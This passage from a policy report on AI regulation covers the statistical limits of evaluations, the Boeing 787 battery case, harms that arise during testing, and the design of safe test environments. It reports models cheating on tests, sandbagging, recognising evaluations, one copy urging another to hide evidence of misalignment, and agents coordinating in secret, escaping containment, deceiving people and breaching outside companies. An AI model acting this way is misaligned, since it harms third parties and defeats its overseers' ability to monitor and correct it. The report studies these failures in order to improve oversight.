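By May 2026 they had changed their recommendation. The new version allows for developers being more optimistic about risk than the rest of society, in which case liability fails to prevent harmful releases even when a company can pay for the damage. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 million and has a 10 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage. The expected damage is $10 million, so the release is a bad idea. A developer who sincerely believes the chance is 1 per cent expects to pay only $1 million, and goes ahead. A tax set in advance could correct this if officials knew what each developer believed, but developers would have a reason to misreport their beliefs.

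Guerreiro and colleagues now favour having a regulator make two decisions. The regulator first chooses between full release and a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, it either approves wider release or orders the product withdrawn. A trial with more users is more likely to reveal something about the risks, but some doubt remains afterwards. The proposal supports the critics of prior approval on one point, because the evidence comes from real users. But it restores the power they wanted to remove, because a developer whose product has uncertain risks needs permission to expand.

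Gans's view has not shifted in the same direction. In a later working paper, he finds that measures applied after harm occurs, especially liability, outperform advance restrictions in many scenarios. This result depends largely on whether developers judge the danger about as well as regulators do and could pay for the damage. Both conditions are doubtful for the largest AI risks.

### When nobody can take the model back

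Monitoring by the host and fast withdrawal, two of the replacements for approval, are of little use once a developer publishes a model's weights, because nobody can monitor or recall the copies.

When harm is hard to reverse, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends not a pause but small experiments that reveal problems while people can still limit the damage. The table gives this some support, because releasing to half the users beats both full release and no release when withdrawal is impossible. But the study does much better than releasing to half the users, and would still do better if it found the harm only a quarter of the time. A developer that publishes a model's weights also can't run a small experiment, because it can't control how many people download them.

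Kapoor and Narayanan reply that refusing permission would not stop the capability from becoming available. Nuclear controls could work because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. To prevent access to dangerous abilities, a government would have to restrict open weights and eventually paid access. Even then, a single discovery that made training cheaper could make these restrictions ineffective.

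They would spend the effort on resilience, society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) had already made resilience the main defence against catastrophe. Resilience against biological weapons means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which helps whether or not an attacker used AI. Resilience against hacking means finding and repairing security flaws in hospitals and power grids as well as in technology companies.

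This is a good reason not to rely on approval alone, but a weaker reason to do without it. The gap is short partly because developers are free to publish their models' weights, so a rule against this might lengthen it, at least until foreign developers caught up. A few months would also be valuable if hospitals used them to repair their systems. And resilience protects people only once it is in place. Kapoor and Narayanan call the US government's record on this "underwhelming", and say the work needs new laws, funding and cooperation between agencies. Developers can publish a model without waiting for any of these.

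## Whether an evaluation can find a risk nobody has described

In the comparison of release policies, studying the model first did well because the laboratory found the harm 60 per cent of the time. That figure was invented, and nobody knows the real one for frontier models. If evaluators can name a harm and count it, they can use statistics to work out how much confidence a clean result justifies. There is less evidence about harms nobody has described, and one of the best-documented cases concerns an aircraft battery.

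### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails each task with probability p, and evaluators run n independent tasks. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, evaluators who see no failures rule out any value of p that would produce that result less than 5 per cent of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

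About 300 trials with no observed failures therefore support a claim that the failure rate is under 1 per cent, and about 30,000 support a claim of under 1 in 10,000. Even a rate just under 1 in 10,000 would mean almost 200 failures a day across the two million daily tasks in the redrafted permit example. The rule also assumes that evaluators notice every failure. If the model that grades the transcripts catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

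AI tests also tend to break the assumption of independence. Suppose the 30,000 trials are 300 tasks, each run 100 times. If the model either always fails a task or never does, the repeats add no information, and the evaluators have only 300 independent trials and a bound of 1 per cent. Repeats usually add some information, so a standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between results on the same task. With 100 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the 30,000 runs are equivalent to about 2,750 independent trials, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 900.

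The trials must also resemble real use. If they omit a kind of task that makes up 1 per cent of what customers do, the model could fail at it every time, and no number of clean trials would show this. Malicious users make the problem worse because they search for a request that makes the model fail. Results also depend on the format of the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that measured safety can differ between formats by about 5 to 20 percentage points, and 5 points is 500 times a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The paper also found that results in one format do not predict the size of the difference.

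### The evaluation gap

Bengio and colleagues write that tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real-world use, a problem they call the "evaluation gap". They describe three limits of current testing.

Many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are supposed to measure. In a multiple-choice test, for example, a model can often find the right answer by a shortcut. Models in some experiments have also underperformed during tests, which researchers call sandbagging.

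Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to behaviour in use. In one experiment, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Finally, testers can't anticipate every way a model might fail. Researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense. Better benchmarks would help with the first two limits, but nobody can build a benchmark for past-tense requests until someone thinks of them. Bengio and colleagues add that when a red team finds no risks, this does not mean the risks are low, particularly if the team had limited access or resources.

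Tests can mislead a regulator by overstating a risk as well as by missing one. Bengio and colleagues also note that test results often seem to overstate how useful a model is in practice, because real tasks are messier. A model that does well on questions about laboratory work may therefore help a would-be attacker less than its score suggests.

### One model, three measurements

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

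| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the tasks' reliable range |

Whether to count cheating as success or failure depends on what the measurement is for. An employer who wants software written properly should count it as failure. An official worried about attacks on computer systems has some reason to count it as success, because finding a flaw in a test also takes skill. If a permit had set the limit at 40 hours without specifying how to treat cheating, the company and the regulator could each have claimed that the evidence supported its position.

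METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The judgement may well have been sensible, but it was less independent than a measurement by METR would have been.

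Other evaluators have had similar trouble. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five models tried to cheat in cyber security tests, at rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. The AI Security Institute also found that raising the usual cap on computing power changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to be moving. An evaluator with a small computing budget may therefore report a lower capability than an attacker with a large one would find.

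### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less informative if the model can distinguish it from real use. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Later that year, Anthropic reported that in about 13 per cent of transcripts from one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested. The figure excludes any suspicion the model did not express. Both results are more than a year old and predate the current models.

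Clean test results can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it believes a situation is real, and it recognises 90 per cent of tests. Only 30 of 300 clean trials then count as evidence, and the upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour in real use rises from 1 per cent to about 10 per cent. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no evidence of how it behaves when it believes a situation is real.

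More realistic tests may help. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI paper, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) reported that models identified simulations based on real conversations as tests far less often than they did traditional tests, and about as often as they mistook real use for a test. This is encouraging for ordinary chat, but long tasks that use many software tools are harder to simulate. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a sealed test environment could identify the institute by name and work out who one of the human operators was.

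GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly blatant, and OpenAI had noticed and reported such incidents. METR took this as a reassuring sign that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR might be more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection.

This reassurance is limited, because catching blatant faults is weak evidence of an ability to catch subtle ones. In some of the incidents OpenAI reported, one copy of the model tried to tell another to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR said a traditional pre-deployment evaluation can't establish whether models are merely getting better at evading monitoring. Establishing that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

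### The Boeing 787 battery

Aviation regulators have much more experience of testing than AI regulators do, but they have also missed dangers in new technology. When existing safety rules do not adequately cover a novel feature of an aircraft, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes special conditions for it. In 2007, the FAA wrote them for the lithium-ion batteries on Boeing's 787. One condition required a design that prevented any self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure, so the FAA had identified this danger before the aircraft entered service.

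Boeing had also investigated short circuits inside battery cells. In a 2006 test, engineers drove a nail into a cell to cause one. The cell gave off smoke, but there was no fire and the neighbouring cells did not overheat. Boeing concluded that a short circuit inside a cell would affect only that cell, and estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

By the rule of three, confirming that rate directly would take about 30 million flight hours without an incident. No manufacturer can fly that many hours before selling an aircraft, so Boeing's estimate had to depend on assumptions about how batteries fail.

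On 7 January 2013, a mechanic found smoke and flames coming from a battery case on a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. The battery was for the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Nine days later, an All Nippon Airways 787 made an emergency landing at Takamatsu in Japan after its main battery overheated and began to smoke. The world's 787s had flown fewer than 100,000 hours in total. If Boeing's estimate had been right, the chance of two or more such events in that time would have been about 1 in 20,000. The FAA and other regulators grounded the aircraft, which returned to service that spring.

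In its 2014 final report on the Boston fire, the US National Transportation Safety Board found that one cell had short-circuited and that the heat had spread to the others. It could not establish what had caused the short circuit. It criticised Boeing for failing to design for the most severe effects of such a fault, and the FAA for failing to notice the omission during certification. The nail test had not reproduced the conditions of a battery installed in an aircraft, so its mild result was a poor basis for assuming that heat would not spread. The board also recommended that the FAA seek advice from independent experts when certifying new technology.

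The case shows how a study can miss a danger that the regulator has already described. The FAA knew that overheating was possible, and Boeing tested one of its causes. But Boeing treated the test result as the worst that could happen, and the certification process did not correct this assumption.

The remedy did not depend on finding the original cause. Boeing added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vented smoke outside the aircraft. In January 2014, a cell overheated in a 787 parked at Tokyo's Narita airport, and the enclosure contained the damage. This protective condition worked because any battery fault would release its heat and smoke in the same place. An equivalent would be harder to build for a general-purpose AI model, whose failures can occur wherever people use it.

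### What open-ended tests have found

Evaluations sometimes reveal behaviour that nobody requested, as the AI Security Institute's simulations did in September 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the pre-release GPT-6 Astra completed a supply chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It created fake identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. Even after the institute clarified in its instructions that only certain local systems were in scope, the model occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

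The model often asked for permission first. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A simple count of attacks would not have shown this detail. The detail suggests a possible fix, which is a system that refuses permission unless a person grants it.

The difficult part is deciding what to simulate. Once evaluators have built the right simulation, a failure this common is easy to find. Ten runs have about a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one attack if the rate is 29.2 per cent, and about a 48 per cent chance if it is 6.3 per cent.

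The choice of test also affects the overall verdict. In its account of the release, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. That could be true on average across OpenAI's tests and still be false in the situations the institute simulated. The institute had switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks, and it warned that the model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. Even so, the 29.2 per cent figure is good evidence of a tendency that a regulator should know about.

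However, the institute knew what kind of failure to look for, because it had already seen agents take unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test. It now considers information from earlier incidents valuable for finding related failures, but it calls spotting failures that no previous model has shown an "urgent and open technical question". The Astra result is therefore strong evidence that evaluators can find a known kind of failure in a new model, but much weaker evidence that they can find an unknown kind.

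Williams and colleagues tried to search more widely. They took people's real conversations with an earlier ChatGPT model, had a newer model write the next reply, and used an automated auditor to look for new kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. They found that this would have exposed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. Nobody had to write a test for it in advance, but the researchers made this check after the release, when they already knew that the behaviour existed.

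They also compared the method's predictions with how often known misbehaviours occurred after several releases in the GPT-5 series. When the frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of change correctly 84 per cent of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 was again on calculator hacking. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high. This seems to have happened mainly because the simulated tools did not behave like the real ones. On average, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming that nothing had changed since the previous model.

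For behaviour that nobody had described, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003 per cent, or 3 in 100,000. By the rule of three, supporting a bound that low takes about 100,000 representative conversations in which the behaviour never appears. A company with hundreds of millions of users can collect that many, and the researchers found that public collections of conversations gave outsiders weaker but useful predictions. But past conversations show only how people used an earlier model. The main experiments also generated one reply at a time and excluded business customers, so they would probably have missed copies of a model leaving notes for each other in a company's shared folders.

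The AI Security Institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that tests hacking ability and has no deliberately planted route for an attacker. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, but GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the models received only an objective and devised new techniques to reach it.

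This is evidence that an open-ended test can reveal more than its designers expected. It also shows that experts can badly misjudge what a model cannot do. The test was flawed because a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer computers, and no human defenders were on duty. The institute warned that the models probably had abilities beyond those it had reported.

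### Estimating what evaluators have missed

One way to estimate how much a search has missed, even without knowing what it missed, is to plant faults and count how many the evaluators find. If they find 18 of 20, their probability of detecting faults of that kind is about 90 per cent. The AI Security Institute has used a similar exercise, an auditing game, to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

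Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one red team finds 20 faults in a model, a second finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so its 15 are probably about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, so about 5 remain undiscovered.

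Both methods are likely to underestimate unfamiliar harms. People can plant only faults they have imagined. Two teams with similar training will look in similar places, so their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate of faults neither team found will be too low. Teams from different professions would give a better estimate, though they might still share a blind spot.

### A floor without a ceiling

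Barnett and Thiergart (2024), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, give the most systematic account of these limits in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. They argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do, by showing that it completes a task, but not an upper bound, because a model that fails today may succeed with further training, better tools or a different approach.

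The paper's main example is GPT-4 Turbo. In one test, it exploited only 5 per cent of software flaws of a common type. When other researchers gave the same model better supporting software, it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several attempts. By the same reasoning, a skilled attacker might still be able to break in using GPT-5.6 Sol, even though the model failed every attempt at Zero Energy. The institute said that better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results.

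Barnett and Thiergart are more hopeful about misuse. They think evaluators can, in principle, judge whether a current model would help an attacker, provided the evaluators are better than the attacker at drawing out its abilities. Access to a version without safety training, or permission to train the model further, might give evaluators that advantage, but they lose much of it if somebody steals or publishes the weights. Evaluators may also outperform amateurs but not a hostile government.

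Predicting what future models will do is harder. Developers often look for precursors, simpler abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Precursors give no warning if they appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or if that ability arrives before the next scheduled test. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current methods could work, even in principle, for a model that might act against people's wishes. Evaluators can give such a model a chance to misbehave while seemingly unobserved. They learn something important if it misbehaves, but good behaviour may only mean that it recognised the test.

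They see unknown threats as a separate limit on evaluation, because evaluators have to decide which abilities to investigate. For example, a language model also trained on genetic data might identify a biological threat that no human had considered. Testing familiar threats more thoroughly would not reveal it.

A clean result has some value, since a model's failure on even easy biology questions is reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart say only that failing to find an ability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the ability is absent. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard evaluators looked and how well similar searches have worked before. Evaluators have some record of past searches for familiar cyber attacks, but almost none for a harm nobody has described.

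*Declare and Justify* (2024), a companion paper, suggests that regulators require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, and that development stop if they cannot. In the invented case, the company would have to state that it expects two million copies to behave like the five hundred in the study, and explain why. An official could judge whether that explanation was good enough without being able to name any particular harm.

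## What happens while the study runs

A trained model can do damage before its release, including during testing. The worked example treated keeping the model away from customers during a three-month study as almost complete protection, with only 1 unit of harm from testing.

### Use inside the company

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a post from January 2025, argues that testing just before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as toys and medical devices. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before anyone outside the company has access to it. METR lists three ways this can happen: theft of the model, misuse by employees, and AI agents that pursue goals nobody intended. The table also includes misuse by customers, which delaying release does prevent, and accidents during testing.

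| Route to harm | Does delaying release prevent it? | What else could limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers misuse the model | Yes, until release | Filters, monitoring |
| Thieves steal the weights | No | Strong security from training onwards |
| Employees misuse the model | No | Restricted access, logs of use |
| Agents pursue unintended goals in company work | No | Monitoring, limits on what agents can reach |
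| Agents under test affect outside systems | No | Containment, live monitoring, a working shutdown |

METR also pointed out that training is harder to reverse than release. A company can withdraw a model from customers or from its own staff, but someone could steal the weights for as long as the company keeps them. METR therefore wanted developers to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use at the latest. It still thought tests before release were probably necessary.

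Outsiders know little about how companies use AI models internally. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, says that models used only inside companies are the ones researchers understand least. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that current rules require little disclosure at this stage, because most legal duties begin at external release. It adds that the internal version of a model may be configured differently and have more privileged access than the version customers get.

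OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes employee use as a formal stage between research and public release, with a safety review before employee use and another before public release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), employees can use a model that has access to the internet and company systems, and OpenAI examines the resulting alerts before public release.

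This is a form of staged release. It is sensible in some ways because employees are few and can report problems quickly, but a model with internet access can affect people who have never heard of it. The redrafted permit in the invented case capped customers at ten thousand and did not mention staff. If the company had 5,000 employees who each ran 20 copies, 100,000 copies could run without breaching the cap.

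### Tests that harmed outsiders

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit flaws in software. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and OpenAI had tried to isolate them from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories (Avcioglu, 2026, *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*).

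Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Shivam reports in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate and hack* that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the activity against Hugging Face.

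OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release. A rule requiring approval only before release would not have covered that model.

The incident began much like the invented case. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note asking other agents for a missing file. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not grasp how significant this was, though their repairs happened to erase the messages. OpenAI resumed testing, and by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. The company's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

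OpenAI says the agents were mainly trying to cheat on their assigned tasks. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. The missing safeguards also mattered. OpenAI later found in an experiment that the instructions and software controls it uses for ChatGPT could cut the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. That is the company's own figure for one set of tasks, but it suggests that a model can be far more dangerous in testing than after release.

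Anthropic reviewed its own tests in response. It halted its cyber security evaluations on 23 July, found three incidents the next day and told the affected organisations on 27 July, according to Financial Express' *How Anthropic’s Claude AI ‘gained unauthorised access’ to 3 organisations*. It made the incidents public on 30 July. The earliest incident dated from April. Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything, according to WTOP News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). In one incident, a model published malicious software that 15 outside systems downloaded.

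Anthropic blamed a configuration error. Its models had been told they had no internet access when they did, and they mostly mistook real systems for part of the exercise. The company found no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. However, Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) notes that the oldest of the three models recognised that it had reached real systems and carried on. Only the newest stopped after concluding that its target was real. Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed a fourth case of unauthorised access in September.

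The AI Security Institute's incident occurred during 122 test runs on seven models between 25 and 28 July. In 10 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project, who rejected its malicious code. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* says the institute contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. The institute later used the test runs to help design its simulations of GPT-6 Astra.

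The institute had deliberately given these agents internet access and switched off some safeguards, so this was not an escape. It thought no real-world harm had resulted, though some actions had limited effects outside the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* lists several causes that the institute identified. Nobody had told the agents not to use the open internet or deceive people, and the institute's monitoring was not designed to follow a test as it ran. The tasks were also nearly impossible, as many of OpenAI's had been.

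KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI told the attorney general it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found. Meta has also said that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to the same article.

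The incidents don't give a single accident rate for AI testing. Anthropic found its first three cases in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 47,000, while the AI Security Institute recorded unsanctioned actions in about 1 run in 12. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, so its higher rate doesn't mean it was more careless. Even at 1 in 47,000, a developer that does more than 100,000 runs can expect incidents.

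The damage was arguably small compared with what an untested model might do. Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the immediate consequences for Hugging Face as limited, but warns that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In the worked example, the study's net gain was 12 units, so it would be worth running unless the harm from testing rose from 1 unit to more than 13. The risk of such harm is a reason to make tests safer, not to stop testing. Even so, Hugging Face was harmed by a test it had never agreed to.

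### Making the tests safer

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and extended live monitoring to all training and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. By November, OpenAI was also training its frontier models without live internet access, and said it could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt.

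OpenAI replayed records of the July incident to see whether its new monitoring would have caught it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that an alert would have come about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The replay probably overstates how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve it. A September incident is better evidence that the monitoring works, although containment failed again. A configuration error let a model in training reach the live internet, the monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

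Anthropic said it would monitor its test environments more closely and tighten its oversight of third parties. It also asked other developers to review their past tests.

The AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and made three changes, described in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Staff must now justify internet access for a test, the institute monitors tests in real time, and it has reconsidered how it designs evaluations and their environments. On 1 October, about two months after the incident, it said it could resume most of its evaluations. A regulator that had required one of the suspended tests would have had to wait for the result or decide without it.

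Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, a November paper from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offers a more general design. Lu would let evaluators relax a model's safeguards inside a test area, but keep a second boundary around it that stays in force throughout. Within this arrangement, the paper proposes four safeguards:

- **Diverse supervisors** assess an agent's proposed actions before it takes them. They can be people or AI systems, and they should examine different concerns or use different evidence. They can still share a blind spot, so their agreement does not prove that an action is safe.
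- **An independent verifier** checks that the other safeguards work. If evaluators are relying on a network having no internet access, for instance, the verifier tests whether that is true.
- **Silent monitoring** records what agents do without giving them any feedback from the monitor. The agents may still suspect that someone is watching.
- **Coordinated shutdown** stops the agents along with any work they have delegated, scheduled or left running. The verifier then checks that everything has stopped.

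The verifier would have been the most useful of these for Anthropic, whose tests depended on a false belief about internet access. For the AI Security Institute, supervisors could have blocked the messages to real people. OpenAI might have needed all four, and also a reliable way for staff who notice strange behaviour to reach someone who can stop the test. Lu's design only partly provides this. OpenAI has since written clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a run.

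Lu concedes that shutting down an agent can't necessarily undo what it has already done to another organisation's systems. The outer boundary, which keeps the agent off the internet, therefore matters most. It also makes tests less realistic, since attackers have internet access, but evaluators may have to accept this when an agent's mistakes would affect people outside the study.

### Slow studies and fast models

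Some studies take so long that developers have moved on to other models before the results appear. Hong and colleagues ran a randomised trial from June to August 2025 to test whether AI helped novices with biological laboratory work. They divided 153 people into two groups, one with access to AI models and the internet and one with access to the internet alone. Participants attempted a series of tasks that together resembled part of the work of producing a virus.

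In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2 per cent) completed the series, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6 per cent) in the other group. Two more successes in the AI group would have reversed the order. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points worse with AI to about 7 points better, so the trial could not rule out that AI had doubled the novices' chance of success. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling, researchers would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as the trial had.

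By the time Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. An equally long trial of GPT-5.6 Sol that began in June 2026 would report results in February 2027, but OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 Astra by November 2026.

An alarming result would have stayed useful for longer. If novices had done much better with a model from mid-2025, officials could reasonably have assumed that more capable successors would help at least as much, unless their safeguards were stronger. Officials can't assume that a reassuring result applies to newer models, because those may be able to do what the older one could not.

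A 30-day review, as discussed in the United States in 2026, would be far too short for such a trial, but evaluators could still answer some useful questions in that time. The table is based on the AI Security Institute's estimates of how long its tests take and on the studies described earlier.

| Question | What it takes | Can a 30-day review answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model score on existing tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking? | A few days to two weeks | Yes |
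| Does it repeat a known kind of misbehaviour? | Days, if a suitable simulation exists | Usually |
| Can experts get past its safeguards? | Several weeks for full red-teaming | It can reveal weaknesses but not show that none remain |
| Can it break into a new and realistic kind of network? | Five months to build Zero Energy | Only if evaluators built the test beforehand |
| Does it help novices do laboratory work? | Three months for the Hong trial, then analysis | No |
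| How will it change schools or jobs? | Probably years of use | No |

A month is long enough to answer questions that evaluators can study by running more copies of the model at once. With enough computing power, 30,000 short trials may take little longer than 300. More computers can't make cells grow faster or students change their habits sooner. Evaluators can avoid some of the delay by building simulations and recruiting volunteers before a model arrives. A regulator could also fund a permanent trial that tests each new model on new participants, although its results would still lag behind the models.

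### Conditions for the study itself

If evaluators give a model multiple-choice questions and no tools, they mainly need to keep the weights secure. A study needs its own protective conditions when the model can act on outside systems, when testers have weakened its safeguards, or when employees will use it for other work during the study. The most dangerous combination is a capable agent with weakened safeguards and a possible route to the internet, as in the OpenAI case.

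The regulator in the invented case has ordered a study of five hundred copies on a sealed network. It should also require someone other than the company to check the seal before the study starts and after any change to the network. A person with the authority to stop the test should be on duty throughout, and should stop it if the monitoring fails. Evaluators should let the model report that a task is impossible, and count that as an acceptable answer. If an agent reaches an outside system, the company should have to tell the system's owner and the regulator within a day.

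The permit also has to cover how the company handles the model internally. Until an early round of tests is complete, employees could use the model only in an isolated environment, and the company would have to protect the weights as though the study had already found a danger. These duties would have to begin before the company applied for permission to release the model, and would also apply to research models it never planned to sell.

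When a study is likely to outlast the model, the limits on use should also apply to more capable successors until the results arrive. Otherwise the company could avoid these limits by releasing a new version, and the regulator would always be studying a model that most customers had stopped using.

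## Whether regulators act on missing or bad results

Limits that last until the results arrive only work if the company delivers the results and regulators respond to them. AI regulation is too new to show how often both happen. Drug and pesticide regulation has a longer record, because US regulators in both fields have for decades let companies sell some products before finishing the research.

In the worked example, officials had a 50 per cent chance of acting on a bad result. When a company must deliver the study after release, more can go wrong before officials decide whether to act. Suppose companies deliver 80 per cent of the studies they are required to, officials read 80 per cent of those, and they act on 80 per cent of the bad results they read. Officials would then act on only about half of the bad results that companies would have reported if they had delivered every study.

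### Drugs on sale before the proof

In 1992, after patients pressed for more flexibility, the FDA created accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious or life-threatening diseases. A company can rely on an indirect measure, such as whether tumours shrink, if the FDA considers it reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a longer life. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, usually while the drug is on sale. The FDA converts the approval to a regular one if the trial confirms the benefit, and can withdraw it if not.

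*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers all 278 applications that the FDA's main drug centre had granted accelerated approval by the end of 2021. For 104 of them, companies had not yet completed the required confirmatory trials, and 35 of those 104 had at least one trial past its original planned completion date. Four were more than five years late, including one nearly 12 years late.

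Two-thirds of the applications with unfinished trials were therefore still on schedule, but many of the trials had barely started. RAPS, an association for regulatory professionals, notes that 70 of the 278 approvals dated from 2020 or 2021, so few of those trials could have been due yet. Some trials are late for innocent reasons. Medical Economics' *FDA accelerates drug approvals but then some follow-up trials lag* mentions two common difficulties, advances in standard treatment and changes in who owns the drug application.

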